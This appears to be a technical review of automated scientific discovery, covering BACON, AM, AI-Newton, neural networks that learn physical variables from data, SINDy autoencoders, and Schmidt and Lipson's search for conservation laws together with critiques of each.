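In *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) used BACON as one of their main examples of the mistake of starting programs from hand-coded representations, which they saw throughout artificial intelligence. People have to organise raw stimuli into concepts before they can reason about them, a process Chalmers and his co-authors call high-level perception. A program that starts from a hand-coded representation skips this process. For Kepler's law, the programmers had already decided that a planet's distance and period mattered and that its brightness and colour did not, so BACON's table held just two numbers for each planet.

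Chalmers and colleagues also reject the reply that BACON models one stage of discovery and that another program could do the perceiving. They argue that perception cannot be separated from the rest of thought even in principle, so no "representation module" could deliver finished tables to a program like BACON.

The history gives the objection a good deal of support. Heeffer's *Models of Scientific Discovery* compares BACON's data with the data available to the scientists whose laws it rediscovered. BACON.1 used three invented planets, with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27, which fit Kepler's law exactly. BACON.3 used real planets, but it received the angle of each planet as seen from the Sun, and Heeffer found no table of these angles in the book where Kepler published the law.

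The law of refraction is a worse case. It says that when light passes from one substance into another, the sines of its angles to the perpendicular stay in a fixed ratio. BACON.4 received the sines, not the angles, so it only had to divide one column by another. Some of the "sines" in the table are greater than 1, which is impossible, so nobody can have measured them. For centuries, scholars relied on Ptolemy's tables. For light passing from air into water, his angles of refraction are 8, 15.5, 22.5, 29 degrees and so on, with each step half a degree smaller than the one before. The pattern is too regular for raw measurements, and Heeffer traces it to a Babylonian method of constructing tables. The numbers fit a quadratic formula perfectly, so a curve-fitting program that received the historical data would have found the wrong law.

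Heeffer also objects, less convincingly, that the three invented planets fit a quadratic formula for P in terms of D, and suspects that BACON.1 missed it because its makers had designed the rules to find Kepler's law. A quadratic can pass through almost any three points because it has three adjustable constants, whereas Kepler's law has only one. The quadratic also fails on real data, since it gives Mercury a negative period.

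The best evidence for Simon's side came out two years before the objection. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon (1990) gave 14 people the distances and periods of the planets without saying what the numbers were, and asked for a law that summarised them. They recorded the participants talking as they worked. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close. The participants mostly searched through possible functions, using heuristics similar to BACON's, and the recordings of the successful ones showed no "creative" process that doesn't also occur in ordinary problem solving.

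This shows that people can get from the two columns to the law without genius or any knowledge of astronomy. It doesn't show how anyone gets the columns, since the participants received the same two that BACON did. They also knew that there was a law to find. According to Heeffer, Kepler had the necessary data for about 17 years before he found the relation in 1618. He was trying proportions taken from music and geometry, because he believed that God had used them to plan the universe. So Kepler needed the right kind of formula as well as the right columns, and BACON's makers had built that kind of formula into its rules.

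Simon and Langley's group conceded much of this. In their 1987 book, as quoted by Heeffer, they guess that inducing laws from data takes only 1 to 10 percent of a scientist's time. They wrote other programs for other parts of the work, and *The Search for Regularity* (Langley, Zytkow and colleagues, 1984) describes these alongside BACON.6. GLAUBER looked for qualitative laws, such as that acids react with alkalis to form salts. STAHL worked out what substances are made of, and the group used it to model the reasoning behind the theory of phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist. DALTON built simple models of molecular structure. The group planned to connect the programs so that they could guide one another. BACON.6 needed more help than its predecessors in one respect, because the user had to supply the possible forms of the law, such as y = ax² + bx + c.

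The disagreement is therefore about whether discovery divides into stages that separate programs can carry out. The objection is right about the Kepler and refraction examples, where whoever prepared the table had already done most of the work. It is weaker against the Ohm example, where the table had no column for conductance or voltage. But someone still had to build a circuit, think of measuring its current, and label the parts so that "wire" and "battery" were the two things that varied.

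The rules have the practical advantage of needing very little data. Miller and Banerjee ran PySR and their rebuilt BACON on a version of Ohm's law with 27 data points. BACON found the right form at every noise level they tested, while PySR found it only when there was no noise. PySR did better on larger and more complicated problems. Miller and Banerjee counted a test as a success if any combination of settings worked, but someone looking for an unknown law could not check whether one had. BACON did well partly because Ohm's law is one of the few formulas it considers.

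### The Automated Mathematician

Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician, or AM, defined concepts in pure mathematics, where there are no measurements. In the mid-1970s Lenat gave it about 100 basic concepts, such as sets, lists and equality, and about 250 heuristics. Each concept was a short Lisp program. AM made new concepts by altering and combining these programs, and used its heuristics to score how interesting the results were and to choose what to work on next.

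One of AM's programs tested whether two lists had the same length, and Lenat interpreted it as numerical equality. Another took two lists and returned a third whose length was the product of the first two lengths, which counted as multiplication. Running multiplication backwards gives the divisors of a number, and the numbers with exactly two divisors are the primes. AM reached all of these concepts, along with the theorem that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. According to Langley and colleagues, AM tended to rank a task as more interesting when several heuristics proposed it.

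Later critics doubted how much of this AM had done itself. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna pointed out in 1984 that the published rules contained undefined phrases, such as "structurally similar", so the work might have been done by code that nobody had described. One rule also gave priority to anything the user had recently mentioned, so AM would spend more time on a concept if Lenat showed an interest in it.

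In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown conceded that any system that produced enough short Lisp programs would produce some that an observer could interpret as mathematical concepts. This is because Lisp is built from operations on lists, and much of elementary mathematics is easy to express in those operations. A small change to a short, meaningful Lisp program therefore often gives another meaningful one, whereas in most languages a random change gives nonsense.

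This moves much of the credit from AM's heuristics to the choice of language. That choice is the same kind of inductive bias as the list of building blocks in symbolic regression, but it is harder to notice because Lisp was designed for programming, not number theory. Lenat and Brown thought the finding was useful in itself and suggested looking for other languages in which short random expressions are likely to mean something. The concession also matters for who recognised the concepts. AM produced a program that returned a list of a certain length, and Lenat called it multiplication.

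### AI-Newton

*AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) combines BACON's way of defining properties with modern formula search, and applies what it learns in one experiment to others. It has one store of simulated mechanics experiments and another of concepts and laws. It starts with objects, their geometry, the settings of each experiment, and coordinates in space and time, but no concept of mass, force or energy.

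It writes every concept as an explicit expression in a special-purpose language, whereas a neural network that learns a variable leaves it as an unnamed internal number. Velocity in the x direction looks like this:

C₀₁ := for every Ball i, dx[i]/dt

The name C₀₁ is just an index. Mass has a different type of definition, which in slightly simplified notation is

C₀₂ := for every Ball i, Intrinsic[hang i from spring s; L[s] − L₀[s]]

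Here L₀ is the natural length of a particular spring s, and L is its length with the ball hanging from it, so the definition specifies how to measure mass. If one ball stretches the spring by 2 cm and another by 6 cm, the system records their masses as 2 and 6. The unit depends on the spring, just as BACON's unit of conductance depended on battery A. To get a ball's mass for another experiment, such as a collision, the system has to hang that ball from spring s.

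The system works in repeated trials, up to 1,200 of them in the tests. At the start of each trial, a program chooses one experiment and a few concepts, balancing combinations that have been productive against ones it has hardly tried. It chooses with help from a neural network that it updates over the course of the trials. Each trial has a time limit, which the system raises only when many attempts in a row have found nothing new. The limit keeps the system on simple experiments until it has the concepts it needs for harder ones.

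The system then searches for laws by looking for formulas that relate the chosen concepts in the chosen experiment, as ordinary symbolic regression would. It also tests general laws that it found earlier. If a law has held in several experiments but fails in this one, the system tries to repair it by adding a simple term.

Energy is an example of this repair. When balls collide elastically, the total of mv² stays the same, where m is a ball's mass and v its speed. (Textbooks use ½mv², but the system leaves out the ½.) When a ball is attached to a spring, mv² is no longer constant. For example, if a ball of mass 1 on a spring of stiffness k = 4 is pulled out by a distance of 1 and released, mv² is 4 as the ball passes the middle, 3 when it is halfway out, and 0 at full stretch. The missing amounts are 0, 1 and 4, which equal k times the square of the stretch. Adding that term makes the total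 constant again. The new term is the spring's potential energy (also without its ½), and the system names it and keeps it. In later experiments, it adds terms for gravity near the Earth's surface and for gravity between planets in the same way.

The search produces many laws that are only rearrangements of one another, so the system simplifies them with the Rosenfeld–Gröbner algorithm from differential algebra, which reduces a set of equations to a minimal set. It also varies the objects and settings one at a time to see what each number in the laws depends on. It treats a number that depends only on the object as an intrinsic property, and one that depends on neither the object nor the settings, like the acceleration of falling balls, as a constant.

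In the last step, the system extracts concepts and general laws. If a quantity stays constant during an experiment, the system registers it as a new concept because it may be useful elsewhere. A law from one experiment becomes a general law if it also holds in several others. Everything goes into the store for the next trial.

Fang and colleagues tested the system on 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and inclined planes. The experiments ranged from a single moving ball to four balls joined by four springs, and the data contained random errors. On average, the system found about 90 concepts and 50 general laws, including the conservation of energy and Newton's second law. The count of 90 may be somewhat high, since the system has no vectors and must handle velocity as separate components.

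The general laws help most with the complicated experiments. For a ball on a tilted plane attached to a spring, the equation of motion in one direction is a full line of products of coordinates, so a direct search would be unlikely to find it. The system instead uses simple cases to find the general law that mass times acceleration, plus one term for springs and one for gravity, equals zero. The long equation then follows by substitution. This is a good reason to define concepts even if someone could, in principle, write every law without them.

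The order of discovery and the definitions both varied across the ten runs that Fang and colleagues analysed. AI-Newton sometimes defined mass by how far a hanging spring stretched and sometimes by how fast a ball on a spring oscillated. Physicists call the first gravitational mass and the second inertial mass. The system detects that the two always agree and keeps only one. This is a sensible way to remove duplicates, but it discards an agreement that Einstein treated as a clue and built general relativity on. The two could hardly have disagreed in these experiments, because the simulations followed Newtonian mechanics, which uses the same mass for both.

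### What AI-Newton had from the start

Fang and colleagues describe the system as working without prior physical knowledge. It did start without named physical concepts or laws, but it still had a lot of other help.

The system started with the categories of ball, spring and inclined plane, so it didn't have to work out that a planet and a small ball on a table belong to the same type. Its language included differentiation, which Newton had to develop for himself. Applying it to position once gives velocity, and applying it again gives acceleration. The language also had a ready-made form for intrinsic properties, so the system didn't have to come up with the idea that an object might have a fixed number, which one experiment could measure for use in all the others. It only had to find which experiments gave useful numbers. Its rule for naming things also favours conserved quantities, which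 physicists learned to value only after centuries of work.

The choice of experiments may matter most. In the simulations, balls collide elastically and each force appears in a simple setting before it appears in a complicated one. One experiment hangs a ball from a fixed spring, which already works as a weighing scale. To test how much this choice mattered, Fang and colleagues removed some experiments at random. The system still found the important laws, though the time it needed changed, so success did not depend on any one carefully chosen case, apart from the very simplest. But the remaining experiments were all clean Newtonian ones. A fairer test would use films of ordinary objects, where friction affects nearly everything, and would leave the system to work out what to measure.

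All the main concepts Fang and colleagues report are composite variables, intrinsic properties or constants. The system did not have to assume an unseen object, because every ball in a simulation appears in its data. It also could not change its mathematical language, which consisted of algebra and differentiation. People would supply the additions that Fang and colleagues suggest, which are vectors, logical reasoning and perhaps natural language for ideas such as inertia that are hard to write as formulas.

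### Naming whatever recurs

AI-Newton names a quantity because it is conserved or belongs to an object. Library learning uses a more general criterion and names an expression if doing so makes a collection of programs or formulas shorter. The expression x·x + y·y + z·z takes 11 symbols, so writing it out in ten formulas takes 110. Defining it once as a function and calling it ten times, at four symbols a call, takes 51.

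DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues introduced in 2020, alternates between solving problems and searching its solutions for pieces worth naming, which it adds to a library and uses as building blocks in the next round. On a set of formulas from school and college physics, it started with arithmetic and basic list operations, but no vectors. It first built parts of vector algebra, such as the length of a vector, and then a general pattern for inverse-square laws, which covers both gravity and the force between electric charges. But the task supplied the quantities in each law, so the new names stand only for combinations of what it already had.

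New terms can still make a large difference to what a program finds. A formula that needs 30 basic symbols may need only six once the library contains the right parts, and a search may easily reach formulas of six symbols even if it could never reach those of 30. AI-Newton gets a similar benefit from its stored concepts, but unlike DreamCoder, it needs a rule about physics to decide what to store.

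LaSR, which Arya Grayeli, Atharva Sehgal and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies a looser version of this idea to symbolic regression. It runs on top of PySR. A language model describes in ordinary English what the best-fitting formulas so far have in common, then uses the descriptions to suggest new formulas. Its "concepts" are therefore sentences rather than sub-expressions with exact definitions. A sentence can express a hunch that no formula captures, such as that the answer probably involves a periodic function. As with InsightSR, though, it is hard to tell whether the hunch came from the data being fitted or from textbooks the language model was trained on.

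## Learning variables from raw measurements

BACON and AI-Newton define new terms, but they start from quantities that people have already chosen to measure. A film of a swinging pendulum doesn't list the angle. Each frame is a grid of brightness values, and a search for formulas relating thousands of pixels would fail. Neural networks can reduce such data to a few variables, but these have no names or definitions.

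### The bottleneck

Most of this work uses an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder turns an observation into a few numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the observation from those numbers alone. Suppose each frame of a pendulum video has 51 × 51 pixels, or 2,601 numbers, and the encoder may pass on only one number. If the decoder can redraw every frame, that number must differ for every position of the pendulum. It then carries the same information as the angle, though it could be the cube of the angle or a more complicated function of it.

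The variables a network encodes in its bottleneck depend on its task. A still picture doesn't show speed, and the decoder doesn't need speed to redraw it. A network that predicts the next frame does need speed, so its input must include at least two frames and its bottleneck must hold at least two numbers.

In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018) gave the decoder a second input, which they call a question. In one test of their network, SciNet, the encoder received 50 positions of a damped pendulum over five seconds. The question was a time up to ten seconds after the start, and the decoder had to give the pendulum's position at that time. Because the encoder does not receive the question, the bottleneck has to hold the information needed to predict the position at any of the possible times.

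The simulated pendulums differed in their damping and in their spring constant, which sets how fast they swing. After training, one of SciNet's three bottleneck numbers tracked the damping almost linearly, another tracked the spring constant, and the third hardly changed. The predictions were off by less than 2% of the starting amplitude. Damping and spring constant are intrinsic properties that were not in the input. But the mass, the amplitude and the starting phase were the same in every run, so the network recovered the only two properties the researchers varied. They also varied the two independently, and the training penalised any dependence between the bottleneck numbers. Iten and colleagues say that separating correlated properties will need further criteria.

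They also prove that if the answers depend on n independent features of the observation, the bottleneck needs at least n numbers, provided the decoder is a smooth function. Without smoothness, one number could hold two by alternating their digits, so that 0.37 and 0.82 become 0.3872. Researchers can use this minimum to count the variables of an unfamiliar system by widening the bottleneck until predictions stop improving. For qubits, the simplest quantum systems, the network received only the probabilities of measurement outcomes. The error levelled off once the bottleneck held about two numbers for one qubit and about six for a pair, which agrees with quantum theory.

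### Angles seen from the Sun

In SciNet's best-known result, the network received the directions of Mars and the Sun as seen from Earth and had to predict both for the following weeks. Seen from Earth, Mars usually drifts one way against the stars but sometimes reverses for a couple of months. The bottleneck held two numbers, and the network could change each number only by adding a fixed amount every week. The data were 3,665 simulated weekly observations from Copernicus's lifetime. After training, the typical error was below 0.4% of a full circle, and the two numbers were linear mixtures of the angles of Earth and Mars measured from the Sun.

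On circular orbits, Earth moves about 6.9° around the Sun each week and Mars about 3.7°, so both angles grow by a fixed amount. Mixtures of the two also change by a fixed amount, such as their sum, which grows by 10.6° a week, and their difference, which grows by 3.2°. The direction of Mars from Earth changes by an amount that varies from week to week.

The training data contained only angles seen from Earth, as Iten and colleagues stress, but the direction of the Sun from Earth is the direction of Earth from the Sun plus half a turn, so one of the two inputs was already equivalent to a heliocentric angle. The designers had also fixed the number of variables, the update rule and the circular orbits. A planet on a real elliptical orbit speeds up and slows down, so the same rule would lead the network towards some other quantity. Iten and colleagues suggest trying increasingly complex update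 rules when the simplest one fails.

The network also did not reach Copernicus's conclusion that the Earth goes around the Sun. In a simple version of Ptolemy's Earth-centred system, Mars moves around a small circle whose centre moves around the Earth on a larger one. If the centre moves at 3.7° a week and Mars moves around the small circle at 6.9° a week, with circles of the right sizes, the predicted directions are identical to those of the Sun-centred system. SciNet's two numbers fit both systems equally well. Calculating the angle of Mars around the Sun from the directions seen from Earth also requires the ratio of the two orbits' sizes, about 1.52. Copernicus calculated that ratio, but in SciNet it must be somewhere in the encoder's unlabelled weights.

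### Counting variables from video

In *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) estimated the number of variables before learning them. They first trained a network with a wide bottleneck to predict the next frames of a video. They then treated each set of bottleneck numbers as a point in space and measured the distances between neighbouring points. Doubling the search radius finds about twice as many neighbours if the points lie along a curve, and about four times as many if they lie on a surface. This rate of growth gives the number of dimensions, which may not be a whole number. A second autoencoder then compresses the points into that many numbers. Zhang and Lipson (2024) explain in *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* that simply shrinking the first network's bottleneck until predictions fail is unreliable,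 because the pictures deteriorate before the bottleneck reaches the right size.

The table gives Chen and colleagues' results for systems with known answers. A double pendulum is one pendulum hanging from another, and its four variables are two angles and two angular velocities. In the elastic version, a spring replaces the upper arm, which adds two variables, the spring's stretch and its rate of change. The swing stick is a two-armed desk toy.

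| System | True number | Their estimate | Four other estimators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circular motion | 2 | 2.19 | 2.66 to 6.33 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.05 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 4.71 | 3.33 to 5.00 |
| Swing stick | 4 | 4.89 | 3.15 to 4.80 |
| Elastic double pendulum | 6 | 5.34 | 4.00 to 5.15 |

The 2021 preprint *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* rounds to the nearest even number, which gives the right answer every time. Ordinary rounding would wrongly give 5 for each of the last three systems. Even numbers make sense in mechanics because each position comes with a velocity, but the researchers supplied that piece of physics.

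According to Columbia Engineering (2022), the program returned 8 variables for an air dancer (the fabric figure that waves outside car lots), 8 for a lava lamp and 24 for a fire. These counts look fragile, because Zhang and Lipson got about 4, 5 and 10 when they reran the method with a 64-number bottleneck in the first stage, and about 4, 5 and 8 with their own method. The lava lamp and fire data also each came from a single YouTube recording, so any count describes what is visible in one clip.

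The variables were hard to interpret. Two of the four for the double pendulum roughly matched the angles of the arms. The team compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, but none fitted well. Each time they restarted the program, it returned the same number of variables but a different set. Columbia Engineering announced the results as "alternative physics", and Hod Lipson, whose laboratory did the work, wondered whether aliens might describe the universe with different variables from ours.

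The learned variables do have a practical use in long-range prediction. The network has to feed its own output back in, and small errors can push a large bottleneck into states that correspond to no possible frame. A bottleneck with only as many numbers as the system needs does not have such states. Chen and colleagues show that, under two assumptions about the network, long predictions from such a bottleneck stay close to physically possible frames, though the predictions can still be wrong about which frame comes next.

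### Why each run gives different variables

The alternative physics has a fairly dull explanation. Take a pendulum making small swings, and choose units in which its angle θ and angular velocity ω obey

dθ/dt = ω
dω/dt = −θ

Now define u = θ + ω and v = θ − ω. A state with θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.1 becomes u = 0.4 and v = 0.2. No information is lost, since θ is half of u + v and ω is half of u − v. The laws become

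du/dt = −v
dv/dt = u

These predict exactly as well as the originals and are just as short. A curved mixture also works. With w = ω + θ² in place of ω, the laws are

dθ/dt = w − θ²
dw/dt = −θ + 2θw − 2θ³

The equations now have five terms instead of two, but they still predict perfectly. A decoder can learn to undo any mixture of this kind, so training a network only on prediction does not favor θ and ω over a mixture of them. The mixture the network learns depends on its random starting weights.

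The mixture does have to be reversible. Kinetic and potential energy can't describe a pendulum quite as well as angle and angular velocity do, although Zhang and Lipson write that they could. Both energies are the same whether the pendulum is to the left or the right, so they can't fully predict where it will be.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved more generally that a network can't separate the independent factors that generated its data, using the data alone, without assumptions about both the network and the data. As *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) explains, a second set of independent factors could have generated the same data, with each new factor depending on all the old ones, so a network that separates one set mixes up the other. For example,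 if a and b are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero, then (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent and follow that curve. Independence alone therefore can't explain why SciNet separated damping from the spring constant. Something else about the network must have helped, perhaps a tendency to learn simple functions.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

SciNet assumes simple dynamics by requiring its variables to change by a fixed amount at each time step. This requirement ruled out using the direction of Mars from Earth as a variable, but it still allowed any linear mixture of the heliocentric angles.

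A stricter requirement is that the law be sparse, meaning that it has few terms. SINDy looks for sparse laws in variables that the user supplies. In *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, Kathleen Champion and colleagues combined it with an autoencoder, so that the variables and the law adjust to each other during training. Training minimises a weighted sum of the error in rebuilding the data, the errors in predicting how fast the data and the learned variables change, and the total size of the law's coefficients. It also periodically deletes terms with small coefficients. The researchers still choose the number of variables and the library of possible terms.

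In one test, researchers hid the three variables of the Lorenz system in 128 measurements, each a mixture of the variables and their cubes. They trained a neural network ten times from different random starts. Two runs gave laws with seven terms, the correct number, and the others had between 10 and more than 20. The better seven-term law matched the form of Lorenz's only after the researchers rescaled two variables and shifted one, and it then had a coefficient of 27.7 where the true value is 28. The two ten-term laws had lower errors than either seven-term law. Choosing by accuracy alone would therefore have given a wrong law, so the researchers preferred the fewest terms. This rule doesn't always identify a single law. On a simulated spiral wave, six runs gave a nonlinear oscillation and three a linear one, with similar errors.

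The third test used a simulated film of a pendulum, and five of the ten runs found the correct equation, in which the angle's acceleration is −sin z. The library contained sin z but not sin(z/2), which the network would have needed if its variable had been twice the angle. By listing sin z, the researchers had more or less settled that the variable would be the angle itself, in radians.

The method needed nearly noise-free data, and later work has mostly tried to relax this requirement. *Bayesian autoencoders for data-driven discovery of coordinates, governing equations and fundamental constants* (2022) states that the original successes were on synthetic data, and adds uncertainty estimates. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) builds noise removal into the same network. Both versions are more robust, but they still rely on their designers to supply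 the library of candidate terms.

Zhang and Lipson wanted to avoid a library altogether. They assumed that good variables change smoothly, and they penalised sudden jumps from frame to frame. Tested on the videos from the earlier Columbia work, their network learned variables that were far smoother than the originals. PySR could also find a formula for them. For the single pendulum, one variable was

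z₀ = (0.27 − 0.15 sin(θ + 1.48)) sin(2θ − 0.9) − 0.74 sin θ − 0.26

The largest term is proportional to the pendulum's horizontal position, but the whole expression is not a standard textbook quantity. For the double pendulum, the new variables shared about as much information with the human ones as the old variables did. Requiring smoothness rules out variables that change abruptly, but many smooth mixtures remain. Zhang and Lipson leave open what conditions would make the choice of variables unique.

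Experiments can narrow the choice of variables further than observation can. A sharp tap changes a pendulum's velocity but, for that instant, not its angle. Moving the bob to a new place while keeping its velocity the same changes only the angle. If each variable may respond to only one of these interventions, u, v and w are excluded because each responds to both. Only angle and angular velocity are left, apart from the choice of scale. But someone with no concept of velocity would struggle to carry out the second intervention. Camps-Valls, Gerhardus and colleagues (2023) also note in *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* that interventions are often impossible for reasons of cost or ethics.

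### Is an unnamed variable a concept?

One answer is that variables are valid if a program can predict well with them. The Columbia team were confident in their four variables for the double pendulum for this reason, even though nobody could say what two of them were. On this view, those two variables are hard for people to interpret but no less valid.

Lipson's own historical example suggests the opposite. People have always known that some things move faster than others, he says, but Newton could discover his law of motion only once velocity and acceleration had been formally defined. Someone who catches a ball predicts its path quite well without any concept of acceleration. Camps-Valls and colleagues also distinguish prediction from understanding, using the example of the Oracle of Delphi, whose accurate predictions often led to disaster because nobody understood them. Kramer notes in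 *Learning state variables for physical systems* that the Columbia variables have no units and that an expert must still work out what they mean.

Under Jantzen's minimum condition, two labels are the same variable if they distinguish the same states. The pair θ and ω distinguishes the same states of the pendulum as the pair u and v, but θ alone does not distinguish the same states as u alone, because two states can share an angle and differ in u. If every restart gives a new mixture, the individual variables depend on the training run, but the number of variables and the set of states they jointly describe do not. Finding that a double pendulum needs four numbers is a real discovery, but it falls short of finding four concepts.

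A stricter condition is that people must be able to state a concept and reuse it. Resistance meets this condition, and so does mass as AI-Newton defines it. A learned variable is defined only by its encoder, and Champion and colleagues warn that theirs may not work on data far from its training data. They suggest that the equation could still apply to such data, with a new encoder trained to fit it. SciNet's damping and spring constant come closer to being concepts, because each belongs to a particular pendulum and together they give its position at times well beyond the five seconds observed. Even so, Iten and colleagues recognised them by plotting the bottleneck numbers against known values.

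Zhang and Lipson, too, score their variables partly by how closely they track the ones physicists already use, so a useful variable that no physicist had thought of could easily score badly. A fairer test would keep the encoder fixed and check whether its variables make other problems easier to learn. The early evidence is discouraging. In experiments by Locatello and colleagues, networks that separated the underlying factors better did not seem to need fewer examples to learn later tasks.

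## Recovering conservation laws from motion data

Since accurate prediction doesn't single out one set of variables, a search needs another criterion for choosing quantities. One possible criterion is that a quantity stays constant while everything else changes. For example, in suitable units, the position x and velocity v of a mass on a spring obey dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −x. If someone pulls the mass out to x = 5 and lets go, x² + v² starts at 25 and remains 25, for instance when x = 3 and v = 4. Apart from a factor of a half, this quantity is the energy.

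A program that only looks for constant formulas will not find the conservation law, because useless formulas can also be constant or nearly so. The formula sin²x + cos²x equals 1 for any data, and 4.56 + 1/(100 + x²) stays between 4.568 and 4.570 throughout the motion. In *Symbolic Regression of Implicit Equations*, Schmidt and Lipson (2010) describe trying to block such answers one kind at a time, in a search for formulas that equal zero on the data. The search first returned x − x. When they added a check that simplified the algebra, it found identities too complicated for the check. When they rewarded formulas for being nonzero away from the data, it found ones that were merely tiny near the data. Methods of this kind failed to find the equation of a circle in any of 20 one-hour runs.

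Even a nontrivial constant may be meaningless. Ball (2009), in *Physics by numbers*, gives the example of the ratio of a species' average life span to its age at maturity. This ratio is similar across species, but the similarity turned out to have no fundamental significance.

### Comparing slopes

Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, proposed a test that trivial formulas fail. If f(x, v) stays constant during the motion, the chain rule of calculus gives

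(∂f/∂x)(dx/dt) + (∂f/∂v)(dv/dt) = 0

where ∂f/∂x is the rate at which f changes when only x changes. Rearranging,

(dx/dt) / (dv/dt) = −(∂f/∂v) / (∂f/∂x)

The left side comes from the data and the right side from the candidate formula. At x = 3 and v = 4, the measured ratio is 4/(−3), or −1.33. The formula x² + v² predicts −8/6, which is the same value, while x² + 2v² predicts −2.67. The nearly constant formula predicts 0 because it doesn't contain v. For sin²x + cos²x, the right side is 0/0, which is undefined, so the formula makes no prediction.

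The program scores each candidate by the average of −log(1 + |measured ratio − predicted ratio|) and uses genetic programming to generate new candidates from the better ones. With this score, it found the equation of the circle in all 20 runs, each in under a minute.

Schmidt and Lipson then tried it on real devices: one or two masses joined by springs on an air track, a pendulum, and a double pendulum. Cameras followed infrared markers on each device, and the researchers calculated velocities and accelerations from the positions. For the double pendulum, with angles θ₁ and θ₂ and angular velocities ω₁ and ω₂, the program found

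k₁ω₁² + k₂ω₂² + k₃ω₁ω₂ cos(θ₁ − θ₂) − k₄ cos θ₁ − k₅ cos θ₂

This is the correct form of the total energy, which physicists call the Hamiltonian when they use it to derive the motion. The search took 30 to 40 hours on 32 processor cores. Starting it with terms from the formulas for simpler devices cut the time to 7 or 8 hours. Each search returned about ten formulas of different lengths, and the researchers picked the one where accuracy jumped.

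The law the program found also depended on which recordings it received. Given only fast, chaotic motion, it found conservation of angular momentum, which holds only approximately for a double pendulum and is most accurate when gravity has little effect. Given only slow swings, it produced approximations valid for small angles. It found the exact energy law only when Schmidt and Lipson combined the two kinds of motion.

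To interpret the constants, they simulated 100 double pendulums with different masses and arm lengths, and had the program relate each constant to those masses and lengths. One number, 19.6, stayed the same for every pendulum, and it is twice the acceleration due to gravity.

The paper attracted wide attention, and the program became the software Eureqa. Ball wrote that the program's solutions contained the underlying physics as well as the observed data. The paper's boldest claim was that the program had worked "without any prior knowledge about physics, kinematics, or geometry".

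### Did the score already contain the physics?

Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, argue that this claim is false. They begin with an error in the published method. The slope test above is for two variables, and a double pendulum has four. Schmidt and Lipson's supplementary material therefore allows a second variable y to change along with x, and defines

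δf/δx = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂y)(dy/dx)
δf/δy = ∂f/∂y + (∂f/∂x)(dx/dy)

where dy/dx and dx/dy are slopes measured from the data. The predicted value of dx/dy is the second quantity divided by the first. But multiplying the first line by dx/dy gives exactly the second line, so the prediction always equals the measured slope, whatever f is. Take the arbitrary formula f = x + 5y at a moment when dx/dy is 2. The two quantities are 3.5 and 7, and their ratio is 2. By this score, nearly every formula is perfect. The supplement carries out the calculation for the energy of the double pendulum and treats the agreement as confirmation.

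Since the program did find correct laws, it presumably used some other score. Hillar and Sommer's best guess is that it looked for formulas that make

(∂f/∂v)/(∂f/∂x) ± (dx/dt)/(dv/dt)

close to zero for some pair of variables, with the researchers choosing the sign. If x is a position and v its velocity, the plus sign leads to

v(∂f/∂x) + (dv/dt)(∂f/∂v) = 0

For a unit mass, Hamilton's equations of motion are ∂H/∂x = −dv/dt and ∂H/∂v = v, where H is the Hamiltonian. Substituting these into the condition gives −v(dv/dt) + v(dv/dt) = 0, so H passes the test.

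With the minus sign, the condition becomes v(∂f/∂x) = (dv/dt)(∂f/∂v), which suits a different function, the Lagrangian. The Lagrangian is kinetic energy minus potential energy, and physicists can also derive the motion from it. For f = ½mv² − U(x), where U is the potential energy, the condition reduces to Newton's second law, m(dv/dt) = −dU/dx. Hillar and Sommer conclude that the score contains classical physics under either sign.

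For a single mass or pendulum, the argument about the plus sign seems too strong. The condition there is just the chain rule, which holds for any conserved quantity in any system. For example, a model of rabbits and foxes whose populations cycle forever can have a conserved quantity that passes the same test, with the two populations in place of x and v. Hamilton's equations imply the condition, but it can be stated without them.

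Hillar and Sommer's argument is stronger for two masses on springs. Conservation requires only that the terms for the two masses together add up to zero. Requiring each mass's terms to cancel separately is an extra assumption, which the energy satisfies because each mass obeys Newton's second law. However, their guess does not explain the most impressive result, the energy of the double pendulum, which fails this stricter test because its kinetic energy contains the product ω₁ω₂.

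The minus sign is the strongest evidence that the program found Lagrangians because people who knew what a Lagrangian was had set it up to do so. A Lagrangian usually changes during the motion, so the definition of a conserved quantity gives no reason to try that sign. Schmidt and Lipson write in the supplement that they modified signs to vary the type of law they searched for.

The claim about geometry fails for the simpler reason that the researchers projected the markers onto the pendulum's plane and used arctangents to turn their positions into joint angles. They also write that the result depends on the choice of variables: positions alone gave the circle on which a pendulum moves, adding velocities gave energy laws, and adding accelerations gave equations of motion. The real but smaller achievement is that a program found the energy formulas of particular devices from noisy recordings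 without a template for them.

*Science* rejected Hillar and Sommer's comment. A bibliography of genetic programming lists an earlier version of the comment, *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (2009), and refers to a rebuttal by Schmidt from the same year. Schmidt and Lipson's 2010 chapter reports further successes with more than two variables, but it gives the score only for a pair, so it doesn't show which version of the score the program used.

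One response is to build the physics in openly. Hills, Grütter and Hudson (2015), in *An algorithm for discovering Lagrangians automatically from data*, search for a Lagrangian that satisfies the principle of least action, from which the equations of motion follow. Trivial answers appear here as well, because some formulas satisfy the principle for every possible motion. Hills and colleagues remove them with a control, an invented motion at constant speed that the right Lagrangian should fail to explain. From simulated data for a nonlinear oscillator, a laptop found

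L = −0.30x² + 0.14x⁴ + 0.20(dx/dt)²

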